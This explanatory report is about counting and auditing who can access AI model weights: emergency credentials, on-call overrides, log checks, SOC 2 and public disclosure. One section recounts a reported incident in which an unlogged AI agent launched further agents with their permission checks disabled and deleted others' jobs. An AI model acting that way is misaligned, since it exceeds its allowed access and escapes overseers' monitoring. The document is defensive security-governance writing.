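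Facebook doesn't explain why the out-of-band network failed, but a backup is useless if it depends on the system that has failed. The company had often rehearsed losing a whole region, but never the entire backbone. It still defended the security measures that had slowed its engineers, because it thought better daily protection was worth a slower recovery from a rare failure. An AI developer could reason the same way about weights and have no emergency route, which RAND recommends at level 5.

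Moving administrators to temporary access creates another way to get locked out. Suppose a company makes all its administrators eligible rather than active, requires approval for every activation and forgets to name any approvers. Approval then falls to the active administrators, but there are none, so nobody can approve an activation. PIM blocks the removal of the last active administrator, which should make this rare, but Microsoft still lists it as a reason to create emergency accounts, along with mobile network failures that prevent administrators from proving who they are.

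### A credential in a safe

Microsoft recommends at least two emergency accounts, normally not tied to any individual employee. Each can administer the whole permission system. They use a different login method from the other administrators' accounts, so that one failure doesn't disable both. They are also exempt from login rules that could block them, such as a requirement to use a particular device. The exemption makes the accounts more reliable in a crisis but removes protections that would hinder a thief.

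Their permissions are permanently active. If an emergency account had to request activation, it would fail along with the request system.

Microsoft advises keeping the credentials, such as physical security keys, in fireproof safes in separate places that several members of the administration team can reach. Anyone who can open a safe and use what is inside is a custodian, so there may be more custodians than the official list names. Someone who has moved to another team still knows the combination until somebody changes it. Microsoft therefore tells companies to change combinations regularly and whenever someone with access leaves, and to review the list of authorized people at least every 90 days. Microsoft's workshop guide *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts* adds that companies should replace the credentials themselves every 90 days, or immediately after staff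 changes.

A company can also split a credential so that nobody can use it alone. In a procedure on Oracle's engineering blog, one person has the password to the store that holds an emergency key, another has the password to the key itself, and a third manages the computer where they use the key. All three must take part, and afterwards they replace the key with a new one.

Splitting a credential among custodians makes theft harder, but it also makes it more likely that someone whose share is needed can't be reached. Suppose each custodian independently has a 1 percent chance of being willing to steal the weights and a 90 percent chance of being reachable in an emergency.

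| Who must act | Chance that enough custodians are willing to steal | Chance that enough custodians are reachable |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of four | 3.9% | 99.99% |
| Any two of four | 0.06% | 99.6% |
| All three of three | 0.0001% | 73% |

Requiring any two of four custodians to act together looks like the best compromise. The figures for theft are optimistic, because a dishonest custodian may only need to phone an honest one and say that the service is down. Still, the first two arrangements have the same four custodians but differ greatly in safety, so a developer that publishes the number of custodians should also say how many must act together.

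Microsoft recommends alerting other administrators by email and text message when an emergency account signs in. In its sample alert, a single sign-in is rated critical. The company that owns the account should then preserve its logs and establish whether the use was a drill, a real emergency or misuse, and whether the person did only what the situation required.

Drills should take place at least every 90 days. Staff sign in, carry out an administrative task and check that the alarm goes off. Without these drills, a company may discover during a crisis that its credentials have expired or its accounts no longer work, according to the workshop guide.

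Drills also raise the number of emergency sign-ins. A company that tests two accounts every quarter will record at least eight a year even if it has no emergencies, so it should report drills separately. A company that reports no sign-ins at all for a quarter has probably skipped its drill.

### A button for whoever is on call

The company can also give people a button in the software that overrides the normal rules, instead of keeping a credential in a safe. Hospitals use this for patient records. *Federated Privileged Identity Management for Break-the-Glass* (Preuveneers and Joosen, 2014) shows a typical screen. It warns the doctor that they are about to override patient security and that the system will log everything they do next as an exception. The doctor must enter a name, password and reason, but can get in within seconds without anyone else's help.

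*Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues in Google's book *Building Secure and Reliable Systems*, recommends generally limiting break-glass access to the team responsible for keeping the service running. Where the procedure bypasses checks on network connections, it recommends allowing this only from "panic rooms", which have extra physical security. A panic room keeps out an intruder in another country who has taken over Ruth's account, but it doesn't reduce the number of employees who could misuse the button.

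The chapter also suggests a break-glass mechanism in which a colleague approves broad access for an unusual task. Because the colleague can refuse, this counts as ordinary just-in-time access with a wider permission.

Engineers usually take turns being on call, and the potential count should include everyone in the rotation, because the schedule already gives each of them a turn. Suppose 24 engineers share the duty, two at a time for a week each, and the button works only for the two on call. Each engineer is on call every 12 weeks, so a thief among them has to wait at most 11 weeks, or less after swapping shifts with a colleague.

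The count should also include anyone who can edit the on-call schedule. If Omar can put himself on call tonight, he is a policy administrator, even if everyone regards editing the schedule as routine office work. If all 200 people in a department can edit it, emergency access adds as many as 200 people to the count.

The button can also increase insider risk while lowering the potential count. Suppose the company in the worked example replaces its sealed credential with a button for 24 of its 180 eligible engineers. The count falls from 199 to 197, because the two custodians without standing access are no longer counted and the button adds nobody new. But those 24 engineers no longer need an approver when they are on call. If approvers refuse 90 percent of thieves, the 180 eligible engineers counted as 18 standing holders for insider risk before the change. With the button, the 24 count in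 full if they are willing to wait until they are on call, and the other 156 count as about 16, for a total of about 40. A developer with such a button should therefore publish how many people can get in without approval.

### How exceptions become routine

The best evidence on how people use emergency access comes from Norwegian hospitals, where staff can override the access rules to open a patient's record. In *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, Røstad and Edsberg (2006) examined the access logs and found overrides "too frequent and widespread to be considered exceptions".

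*Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal* (Hystad, 2014), a master's thesis on access to electronic patient records, reports Røstad's finding that staff at eight hospitals used an override for 17 percent of all record openings in one month. A later review, *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, cites a Norwegian study in which about 45 percent of users opened roughly half of 100,000 patient records with an override. The two figures may well come from the same logs. If staff open a record six times in a month and use an override once, the record counts toward the half, but only one of its six openings counts toward the 17 percent.

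Other hospitals had similar results. At Rikshospitalet in Oslo, overrides accounted for about 15 percent of opened documents in 2008. At a hospital trust in southern Norway, Hystad counted 33,577 overrides in August and September 2013, or about 550 a day. The year before, the trust had switched to a system meant to match permissions more closely to each patient's treatment. All of these figures come from Norway, so hospitals elsewhere may have fewer overrides.

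Very few of the overrides were for emergencies. The Norwegian systems offer a general override, for which staff choose a reason from a list, and a separate emergency override. Staff at the eight hospitals used the emergency override only 67 times in the month, and it made up 180 of the 33,577 overrides at the southern trust. Staff there most often chose quality control as their reason (10,031 times). Secretaries averaged 20 overrides each over the two months, while senior doctors averaged eight.

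So staff came to use the general override routinely but still rarely used the emergency override. The emergency override is harder to use because staff must type a reason, and Norway's security code for the health sector requires hospitals to follow up every use as an irregularity. But its use may have stayed rare mainly because staff had an easier option. At an AI company, the easier option is an ordinary request, which stays easier only if approvers answer quickly.

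If 17 percent of the 300 activations in the worked example had gone through the emergency route, the alarm would have gone off 51 times in the quarter, or about four times a week. People would soon stop reacting to it. Barrett and colleagues warn that break-glass use can become routine, and they treat frequent use as a sign that engineers need a safer, ordinary route for the task. Røstad and Edsberg likewise found that the reasons staff gave for overriding the rules, when informative, could show which ordinary permissions were missing.

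Emergency access should be used less often for model weights than in hospitals. Hospitals allow access when in doubt, because refusing it could harm a patient and it is hard to predict who will treat whom. An AI company knows fairly well which engineers repair its weight-loading software, and keeping a model offline for an hour usually costs the company money without endangering anyone's life.

In May 2025, Anthropic planned to reduce the "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls and to improve its metrics for checking that staff resolve exceptions on time. It evidently expected to close exceptions eventually, but it didn't say how many there were or whether any involved weights. A "bypass" could be a deliberate emergency route or an old server that the new controls didn't yet cover. Anthropic's description of two-party control doesn't mention an emergency route.

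If an exception lets someone read the weights without asking permission until March, when an engineer will fix an old server, that person has standing access until March. The developer should count them as a standing holder, even if it recorded the arrangement as temporary.

### What a review can't undo

Break-glass procedures replace prior approval with review after the event. The prospect of review evidently deters people, even from legitimate use. In a survey of 395 Norwegian health workers that Hystad cites, 5 percent said they had at least once avoided reading information they should have read, because the log would show it. In another survey, with 264 respondents, 15 percent said the thought of the log had stopped them. Yet 18 percent in the first survey and 14 percent in the second admitted to reading patient records without a professional reason.

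A review deters people only if they expect someone to carry it out. Checking 550 overrides a day at two minutes each would take more than 18 hours. Røstad and Edsberg concluded that hospitals could not feasibly check their logs for misuse, because the logs were too long and the recorded reasons too vague. *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, a Norwegian master's thesis, simulated the task for a large hospital and found that checking even a few percent of the entries would be a very big job. Software can narrow the search. In a trial at Oslo University Hospital, a program scored 7.3 million record openings for unusual patterns and gave 150 of them an especially high score, and managers then followed up 29.

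The southern trust, by contrast, had about three emergency overrides a day, which one person could check in six minutes. A company can check every use of its emergency route if it keeps that route separate from its other exceptions and uses it rarely.

At Google, teams usually review their own use of break-glass (emergency) access, often in a weekly meeting. Colleagues are likely to notice when someone repeatedly uses it to reach something they don't need. A central team looks for outside intruders, who may leave a few odd traces in each of several teams' logs. Even so, reviewers may not be able to tell what happened. Emergency access often lets a person run any command, and a log entry recording that someone opened a session doesn't show what they did in it. Barrett and colleagues add that a knowledgeable insider can easily evade many tools that record commands.

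Even a perfect review of emergency access can't bring back a copy of the weights. Preuveneers and Joosen trace the idea of overriding access rules to Povey, an early advocate who proposed it for actions that the system can reverse. An administrator can restore a file that a user deleted by mistake, but can't recall one that the user sent to another country. Over a fast connection, a compressed copy of the weights can leave within a couple of minutes. An alarm that takes five minutes to reach someone who can block the account would come too late to stop it, as would a weekly review meeting.

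Review also deters only people who expect to face consequences. It doesn't deter a spy who plans to leave the country that evening, or an outsider using Ruth's account, since the log will lead to Ruth instead.

The alarm is much more useful if data can leave only slowly. If copying the weights takes 11 hours, as in the earlier example, the security team has time to wake up, phone Ruth and cut off the account. A developer that relies on an alarm should therefore also publish how long copying would take.

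### When a custodian counts as a standing holder

Emergency accounts are hard to classify as standing or temporary access because their permissions are always active but normally unused. A company could give every engineer only temporary access, announce that nobody has standing access, and still have two permanently active accounts whose credentials several people can take from a safe.

A workable rule is to count a custodian as a standing holder if they can get the credential and use it to read the weights at any time without anyone else's help. An alarm doesn't change the count, because it goes off only after the custodian has signed in. A policy that reserves the credential for emergencies doesn't change it either, because a thief would ignore the policy.

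| Emergency arrangement | Who joins the standing count | Who joins the potential count |
|---|---|---|
| Each custodian can use the credential alone, and the account can read the weights | All custodians | All custodians |
| Two custodians must act together | Nobody | All custodians |
| Each custodian can use the credential alone, but the account can only change permissions | Nobody | All custodians, as policy administrators |
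| An on-call engineer presses a button and gets access that expires | Nobody | Everyone on the on-call schedule |
| On-call engineers have access throughout their shift | Whoever is on call that day | Everyone on the on-call schedule |

The count depends on what each person can actually do. If a credential is split between two safes and one custodian has learned both combinations, that custodian can act alone and counts as a standing holder.

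An engineer with a button stays out of the standing count because no permission is in force until they press it.

The rule can overstate the danger from outsiders. An intruder who takes over a custodian's laptop can't open a safe, so a lone custodian is less useful to that intruder than an engineer whose ordinary account can always read the weights. A developer can say so next to the number. But a company that dislikes the higher count can require two custodians to act together, which takes little effort and removes the lone custodians from the standing count.

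The worked example left two custodians out of the standing count, which is correct if using the credential takes two people. If each custodian could use it alone, the standing count would rise from 12 to 14, the period count from 57 to 59 and the momentary count from 12.6 to 14.6. The potential count would stay at 199, because it already includes them.

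## Checking the count against permissions and logs

The accuracy of the example company's counts, 199 and 57, depends on its records. If the company has forgotten a backup copy of the weights or lost part of a log, both numbers may be too low, and someone who sees only the totals couldn't tell. An auditor can find such errors. The auditor may be an employee from another department or someone from an outside firm, but shouldn't be Omar or anyone else who runs the permission system, because the audit covers their work too.

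### Finding every copy

The auditor first lists every place that stores or loads the weights, because starting with a list of people would miss any access route the developer had forgotten. Besides the main storage account, these places usually include backups, copies in other data centers, snapshots saved during training, compressed versions, test folders, and the disks and memory of the servers that run the model.

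The developer should already have a register of these places, but the auditor also has to look for copies that aren't in it. Storage bills help because terabyte-sized files cost money to keep. Records of large transfers inside the company's network help too. The auditor can also search by hash, a short code computed from a file's contents that is the same for identical files. This search will miss compressed copies, because they have different hashes.

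Encryption can shorten the list of people with access to the weights. The auditor can leave out anyone who can open an encrypted file but can't use the key, because that person gets only scrambled data. But different teams often manage the files and the keys, so the auditor has to compare the two sets of permissions to find people who appear in both.

### Turning permissions into people

For each place on the list, the auditor exports the live settings from the permission software, because a written policy only shows who should have access and a team's spreadsheet may be out of date. The exports should all come from the same day, or an engineer who changes teams between two exports may be missing from both.

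Groups need the most care. Suppose the role that can read the weights has two entries, Ruth and a group called "inference engineering". The group contains 28 people, including Ruth, and a smaller group of 14, three of whom are also among the 28. If the role passes down to the smaller group, the two entries stand for 28 + 14 − 3 = 39 people. Some permission systems pass roles down this way and others don't, so the auditor should check what a member of the smaller group can actually do.

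Software can also fill a group automatically, for instance with everyone whose personnel record lists the inference department. Anyone who can edit that field can make a colleague eligible, so they count as a policy administrator even if they work in human resources.

The auditor then adds the emergency custodians and the remaining policy administrators, who often appear in other records. These records include the list of people who know the safe combinations, the on-call schedule and the list of who can edit it, and the records showing who owns the cloud accounts and which engineers can approve changes to the access rules.

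The result is a list of accounts, which the auditor matches to people using staff and contractor records. The worked example gave everyone one account, but a real export might contain 231 accounts, of which 20 belong to programs and 12 are second accounts that people use for administrative work. That leaves 199 people. If a team shares an account, the auditor counts everyone who knows the password. For each program, the auditor finds out who can change its code or log in to its server, since these people can reach the weights indirectly.

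Finally, the auditor picks some employees who are not on the list and checks what the software would let them do. An auditor who checks only the names on the list can find people who shouldn't be on it, but not people who were left off it.

### What each record proves

The settings show who can get access today. To find out who had it during the past quarter, the auditor needs logs.

| Record | What it proves | What it leaves open |
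|---|---|---|
| Permission settings on one date | Who had access or could request it that day | Whether anyone did |
| Grant log | Whom the system allowed in, and for how long | Whether they opened the weights |
| Read log | Which account opened which file, and when | Who was using the account, and who else could have |
| Log of changes to the settings | Who changed the rules, and when | What the rules were before the log began |

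An auditor who works only from the grant log and the read log will miss the 135 eligible people who never requested access, because neither log records who was eligible. To work out the potential count for a past date, the auditor needs a saved copy of that day's settings, or the current settings and a complete log of changes since then.

A read log also doesn't show every way of getting the weights. Servers that run the model load the files when they start, and the log records these reads under the program's account. An engineer with full control of such a server may be able to copy the weights from its memory without opening the stored files, so the auditor needs those servers' login records too.

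### Comparing grants with reads

In the worked example, the settings showed 12 standing holders and the grant log showed 45 people who activated access. Suppose the auditor now compares both records with the read log for the same 90 days.

| Permission on record | People who opened the weights | People with no recorded read |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 41 | 4 |
| Standing access | 5 | 7 |
| None | 3 | |

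The 11 people who had permission but didn't open the weights stay in the period count. Three others opened the weights with no permission on record, and their access needs an explanation.

Two of them are eligible engineers who each received a four-hour grant on a weekend when the grant log was out of service. The approvers' messages confirm the grants. The third is a storage technician who opened a backup. The backup system has its own role, which six people hold permanently. The company had left this system off its list of places that store weights, and the original count included none of the six.

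| Measure | Before the audit | After the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Standing count | 12 | 18 |
| Potential count | 199 | 205 |
| Period count | 57 | 65 |
| Momentary count | 12.6 | 18.6 |

A single unexplained read leads the auditor to raise the standing count by 50 percent. Five of the six technicians appear in neither log, and the auditor would have missed all six if the backup system had not recorded reads.

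The times need to match as well as the names. A read logged 20 minutes after Ruth's activation ended may mean that she still had access after it should have expired. The same gap can appear when the clocks on two computers differ, so the auditor should check the clocks before accusing anyone.

### Testing requests and expiries

The auditor next draws a sample of, say, 30 of the 300 activations and traces each one to check whether the person was eligible at the time, who approved the request, whether the rules allowed the approver to do so, and whether the permission ended when it should have. If all 30 are in order, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that no more than about 10 percent of the activations broke the rules.

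The auditor should also start from a sample of reads and look for the permission behind each one, because a sample from the grant log can't reveal access that was never recorded there. In the example, only the sample of reads could have led to the storage technician.

Live tests can settle questions that records leave open. With the company's agreement, a tester can:

- request access from an account that shouldn't be eligible
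- try to approve their own request
- keep a file open while an activation expires, then try to read more of it
- open a harmless test file and check that the read log records it

An auditor would learn more from testing whether permissions expire once on each system that holds weights than from running thirty such tests on one system, because software that ends a permission correctly once will usually do so again under the same settings. People are less consistent, so the auditor needs many more cases to judge how they handle approvals.

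### When the record is incomplete

A developer can take the standing and potential counts from the settings alone, but the period count depends more on logs. If the developer loses its logs, it can't later reconstruct who held temporary access in March.

The large cloud providers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, record changes to a customer's settings by default, but not every read of a stored file. The customer has to switch on logging for reads and may pay extra for it. If the example company had not switched it on, the auditor would have had no record of reads to compare with the company's grants.

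Other logs don't last long enough. Microsoft's permission software keeps its history for 30 days unless the customer exports it. At the example company, a log of the last 30 days would include about 40 of the 45 people who activated access in the quarter, because most of them ask several times. The period count would be 52 instead of 57. But if each of the 45 had asked only once, at a random time, the log would include about 15 of them, and the count would be 27. Short-lived logs therefore miss the most people where access is rarely used, so a company that has cut down on requests may most need to keep its logs for longer.

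Omar might also be able to delete entries. A company can prevent this by immediately copying each entry to a separate system that he can't change. It can also make tampering visible by including in each entry a hash of the previous entry. If Omar alters the fiftieth entry, its hash no longer matches the hash stored in the fifty-first. He could recalculate all the later hashes, so the company should regularly send the latest hash to someone outside his control. These measures don't help if the software never wrote the entry.

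### The agent that nobody was logging

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report describes a real example of such a gap, in which an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. According to the blog post of the same name about the report, Anthropic did not log this employee's use of AI, and its automated monitoring did not cover it. Outdated instructions caused the agent to start more agents with their permission checks switched off, and the monitoring did not cover these either.

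Staff noticed only because jobs had been deleted. Anthropic thinks the agent responsible meant to delete only its own jobs and deleted the others by mistake, but it can't confirm this without a record of what the agent did. New controls would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the permission checks. However, thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* quotes the company's admission that monitoring "still doesn't cover all employees and all usage" on such clusters.

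The incident shows that one employee's activity on a very sensitive system can fall outside a company's monitoring, and that the company may learn of it only through visible damage. If an agent had only read files, there would have been no deleted jobs for anyone to notice. The incident doesn't prove that Anthropic would miscount the people who can reach its weights, because the missing record concerned the agents' behavior, and the public accounts don't establish whether the cluster held weights or whether its ordinary access logs worked.

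Agents also make a complete read log harder to interpret. If Ruth's agent opens the weights through her account, the log records the read under her name. The headcount is still right, since she is the person with access, but an investigator can't tell from the log whether she or the agent opened the weights. A developer can avoid this by giving each agent its own account and recording who started it.

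Another failure described in the same Risk Report shows why it is useful to keep two separate records. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic ran the conversations of about 50,000 outside contractors without the filters that block help with biological weapons. The Next Web reported the number of exchanges in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic could still investigate because it had kept transcripts. An AI model searched them and flagged 62 conversations that weren't part of authorized testing, and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in those conversations.

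The filter failure also resembles the forgotten backup in the worked example. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), another blog post, says Anthropic left the contractor system out of its February risk assessment. The post recommends keeping logs running when someone switches off a protection, comparing separate records automatically, and regularly testing a system with inputs that should set off an alarm. For access to weights, that means the grant log and the read log should not depend on the same switch, and someone should regularly open a test file to check that reads are still being logged.

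Sampled logs can't replace complete ones for checking the count. Anthropic's monitoring for misbehavior by AI models covers all of some kinds of internal traffic but only 0.2 percent or less of others. That rate may be enough to notice a model that misbehaves often. But if a read log kept only 0.2 percent of its entries, someone who had opened the weights ten times would have about a 2 percent chance of appearing in it.

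### What the EU Code requires

Developers can voluntarily follow the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (2025) to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter, which is for developers of the most capable models, covers several steps of this audit. These developers should keep a secure register of all devices and locations that store the weights. They should explicitly authorize only the people and software that need access, enforce these authorizations with multi-factor authentication, and audit them at least every six months.

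The Code also calls for background checks on employees and contractors who have access to the weights or "might reasonably obtain" it, and on those who could reach the systems that manage this access. These are nearly the same people as in the potential count. A developer needs a list of them to carry out the checks, so it should be able to count them with little extra work.

The Code sets no maximum number of people and doesn't require developers to publish how many they have authorized. Developers may also replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. A six-monthly audit of permissions doesn't necessarily produce a period count. If the grant log goes back only 30 days, the auditor can't see who held temporary access in the other five months.

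### What a SOC 2 report covers

Companies often answer questions about their security with a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accounting firm examines their controls under standards from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. For a Type 1 report, the firm assesses whether the controls were suitably designed on a given date. For a Type 2 report, it also assesses whether they worked over a period, often three to 12 months.

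When a control operates many times, as the approval of access requests does, the auditor usually tests a sample. Suppose six of the example company's 300 activations skipped the required approval and the auditor examines 25 at random. There is a 59 percent chance that the sample contains none of the six, in which case the auditor could truthfully report finding no exceptions.

Even a perfect audit result would not verify a headcount, because the auditor gives an opinion on whether controls met certain criteria, such as whether the company authorizes new users and removes access for those who leave. A company with 20 people eligible for access and one with 2,000 could both pass. The company being audited also decides which systems the report covers, so a report on its service for customers may leave out the cluster where it trains unreleased models.

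The full version of a SOC 2 report, which companies normally share only in confidence, describes the systems in scope, the controls, the auditor's tests and any exceptions. A reader can use it to check whether the weights are in scope, whether the auditor tested temporary access as well as permanent permissions, and how the auditor made sure the list of access requests was complete before sampling from it.

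A developer that wants an accounting firm to check its count of people with access can commission an agreed-upon procedures engagement. The accountant carries out steps that the developer specifies and reports the results without giving an overall opinion. For example, the accountant could export the access settings on March 31, expand every group into its member accounts, match the accounts to staff records and report the number of people.

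### Whether METR can check Anthropic's list

An evaluator that works inside a company might be able to check the company's count of people with access to model weights without a formal audit. In October 2026, Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The team has six people, with company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

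Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that METR's access to internal tools roughly matches that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, and that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can demand redactions in narrow, predefined categories, such as customer data and model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

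None of these terms shows that METR can see the permission settings or logs for model weights. Having the same tools as a risk-assessment team would let METR see them only if that team can, and many companies restrict such records to security staff. The terms also don't show that METR has verified who can reach Anthropic's weights, or that it has tried to.

METR's recent publications concern other subjects. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the internal version of the August report, because Anthropic had engaged the reviewers before it announced the new arrangement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much deeper access, but it examined how far AI speeds up the company's research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public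 information from it, and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

That format would suit a headcount, because an evaluator could confirm the total, list the systems and logs it had checked, and state whether any finding depended on withheld information, all without naming any employees. In early 2026, a METR staff member also spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Someone with that skill could try to open a test file without leaving an entry in the read log, which would reveal more about the log than any document describing it.

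Evaluators with such access may also belong in the count. If METR's six people can request the weights, they are eligible, and the potential count should include them even though a count of Anthropic's employees would not.

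## Publishing the number and comparing it over time

Suppose the example company once gave all 192 of its engineers standing access, then moved 180 of them to just-in-time access. Leaving aside for now the six backup technicians the auditor found, its 90-day figures change as follows.

| Measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing count | 192 | 12 | −94% |
| Access-hours | 414,720 | 27,120 | −93% |
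| Momentary count | 192 | 12.6 | −93% |
| Period count | 192 | 57 | −70% |
| Potential count | 199 | 199 | None |

The company could truthfully announce that it had cut standing access to its weights by 94 percent, even though everyone who could get to the weights before the change still can. Anthropic's August 2026 statement about reducing standing access, which gave no figures, could describe a change like this.

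The change does reduce the risk from stolen accounts. An intruder who needs an open permission immediately used to have 192 useful accounts to choose from and now has about 13. One who stays hidden for 90 days would find only 57, unless they risked requesting access themselves.

The gain against a dishonest employee is smaller and depends on the approvers. The next table converts the 180 eligible engineers into the number of people with standing access who would pose the same insider risk, assuming each thief requests access once.

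| Share of thieves' requests refused | Equivalent standing holders, previously 192 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 192 | 0% |
| 5 percent | 183 | 5% |
| 50 percent | 102 | 47% |
| 90 percent | 30 | 84% |

Software approves two thirds of this company's access grants, so a thief who qualifies for automatic approval belongs in the first row. That thief must now file a request giving a name and a reason, which may deter someone who wants to keep their job.

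### Other reasons the number moves

A new definition can abruptly change the count. If the company reported 199 people last year and reports only standing holders this year, the number falls to 12. Smaller changes, such as leaving out contractors or measuring the period count over 30 days instead of 90, are harder to spot. When a developer changes its definition, it should also recalculate the previous figure using the new definition, so that readers can compare the two.

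New models and new storage locations usually increase the number of people with access. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the blog post, reports that the company expects weights to become harder to protect as it adds computing capacity from several providers with uneven security. Each new site may bring its own administrators and backups. A new model can also make the average number of people per model look better. Suppose the company trains a small model for one team, and 21 of the 199 people can reach its weights. The average falls from 199 to 110, although nobody has lost access.

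Sometimes an audit finds a location that already existed but had not been counted. The company should then correct its earlier figures too, because readers who saw the standing count rise to 18 after the audit might think it had begun granting permissions more freely. Anthropic made a similar correction to a risk rating, according to the same blog post. It retroactively worsened its assessment of one biological and chemical weapons risk after discovering that filters had been off for 11 months.

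Hiring can raise the number of people with access while lowering the percentage. If the company grows from 1,000 employees to 1,300 and the potential count rises from 199 to 239, the share of staff who can get to the weights falls from 19.9 percent to 18.4 percent. The number matters more here, because the 40 additional people create more chances for a theft whatever the other employees do. A stable count can also conceal turnover. If 30 people leave the list during a year and 30 others join it, the count is 199 at the start and end of the year, but 229 people were on the list at some point, and any of those who left may have kept a copy.

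A company that always counts on March 31 could lower its published count by removing 100 people's eligibility on March 30 and restoring it on April 2. Publishing the highest count of the quarter would prevent this. Published figures can also be out of date. The Next Web notes that Anthropic's August report came out on August 14 but covered events only up to July 15. thezvi comments that a one-month lag would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long.

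A developer can deal with most of these problems by explaining how it got from the last count to the current one, much as a company's accounts explain a change in its cash. Suppose the example company had already published a potential count of 199 for March 31 when the auditor found the technicians.

| Step | People |
|---|---|
| Published count for March 31 | 199 |
| Backup technicians missed in that count | +6 |
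| Corrected count for March 31 | 205 |
| Joined a team that may request access | +24 |
| Gained access through a new data center | +9 |
| Left the company | −8 |
| Stayed, but lost their access or eligibility | −31 |
| Count for June 30 | 199 |

In the three months between the two published figures, 33 people gained a way to reach the weights and 39 lost one. Both figures were 199, so someone who saw only those would think nothing had changed.

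### A sample disclosure

The company's corrected statement for the first quarter could read like this.

> On March 31, 205 people had access to our model weights or could get it by a route our systems allow. Of these, 18 had standing access, and the others could request access, held emergency credentials or could change the access rules. Between January 1 and March 31, 65 people held access at some time, with an average of 18.6 holding it at any given moment. We logged 320 requests for access. Software approved 200 automatically, in about five seconds each. Staff approved 100, with a median wait of 40 minutes, and refused 20. Each grant lasted four hours, and 90 of the 300 grants began less than an hour after an earlier grant to the same person ended. Four people hold emergency credentials, and two of them must act together to use them. Nobody used the credentials this quarter, and we did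 not hold a drill. These figures cover all our models, released or not, and every copy we know of, including backups. They include contractors but exclude programs, people who can only query a model, and people whose only role is to approve requests. They also exclude our cloud provider's technicians, because we rely on the provider's hardware to keep them from reading the weights. An outside auditor compared our permission settings with our logs. The log of grants failed for one weekend, and we found two more grants in approvers' messages. We included these in the headcounts but not in the figures on requests. We previously reported 199 people for March 31, which left out six people with access to a backup system. A year earlier, by the definition we use now, 205 people had access or could get it, and 198 of them had standing access.

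The largest number comes first, in case a newspaper quotes only one. The last sentence credits the company with moving engineers off standing access but makes clear that the move removed nobody from the list. Readers who distrust the cloud provider's hardware can treat 205 as too low.

### What an attacker would learn

A foreign intelligence service that reads the statement learns that 205 people are worth approaching, but not who they are. It can already find many of them through job advertisements, conference talks and professional networking sites, and would hardly change its plans if the number were 150. A dishonest engineer learns even less, because anyone who uses the request system knows roughly how it works.

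Some of the other details are more useful to an attacker. A thief who knows how long grants last and how fast data can leave can work out how many renewals a theft would take. From the reference to a backup system, outsiders can learn about a small group with permanent permissions whom the company had overlooked until recently. Publishing small numbers with a team or city is also risky, because a spy may need only a staff directory to identify "two administrators in Dublin".

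Anthropic withheld part of the text on two-party approval from two of its 2026 reports, giving a different reason each time. In its February report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it cited "public safety considerations". In its April report on Claude Mythos Preview, it described the rule in the same words but cited "intellectual property protection". The public can't tell whether the hidden text changed or only the stated reason did, or whether the text concerns a small exception or a large one.

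In August, Anthropic redacted caveats to six of its ten security controls. It also withheld specific weaknesses in its monitoring of AI agents, partly to keep them out of the data that developers use to train future models. Withholding them makes sense because the monitoring works less well once an attacker understands it. In April, Anthropic said that this monitoring relies "to a significant extent on security by obscurity". Publishing a headcount is different, because knowing that there are 205 employees doesn't make them easier to bribe.

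A developer may also have a commercial reason to keep the number private. If it publishes 205 and its competitors publish nothing, customers may conclude that it is the careless one. A developer that withholds the number for this reason should say so instead of citing security.

### Full figures for an auditor, ranges for the public

A developer that doesn't want to publish everything can give the full figures to an auditor and a shorter version to the public. Anthropic has used a similar arrangement for redacted text since its 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk. For that report, it gave all the withheld passages to an internal review team and to METR, and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate (Anthropic, 2025).

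METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) shows what an outside reviewer can tell the public about redacted text. METR considered the scope of the redactions, whether the stated reasons were right, whether Anthropic had struck a reasonable balance with the public interest, and whether any redacted passage mattered to METR's disagreements with the report. Anthropic had labeled four of the five redactions as intellectual property. METR found that one of these contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive. The fifth, which Anthropic had withheld for public safety, was almost certainly the text about two-party approval. METR would have labeled it "public safety and operational security".

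METR concluded that publishing any of the five passages would have some downside for Anthropic and add little to the public's understanding of the risk, although Anthropic could safely release part of one. This is some reassurance about the hidden text on two-party approval, but METR was assessing the risk that an AI model sabotages its developer. A reader worried about employees stealing weights might learn more from the hidden text than METR's conclusion suggests.

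For a headcount, the division could look like this.

| Information | Public | Auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Headcounts | Ranges, and whether each count rose or fell | Exact numbers and names |
| Definitions, dates and exclusions | In full | In full |
| Approval | Rounded refusal rate and share approved automatically | What the software checks, and each approver's record |
| Length of grants and limits on outgoing data | Nothing | Exact values |
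| Emergency access | Whether one person can use it alone | Custodians' names and where the credentials are |
| Known gaps, such as lost logs | After the developer closes them | Immediately |

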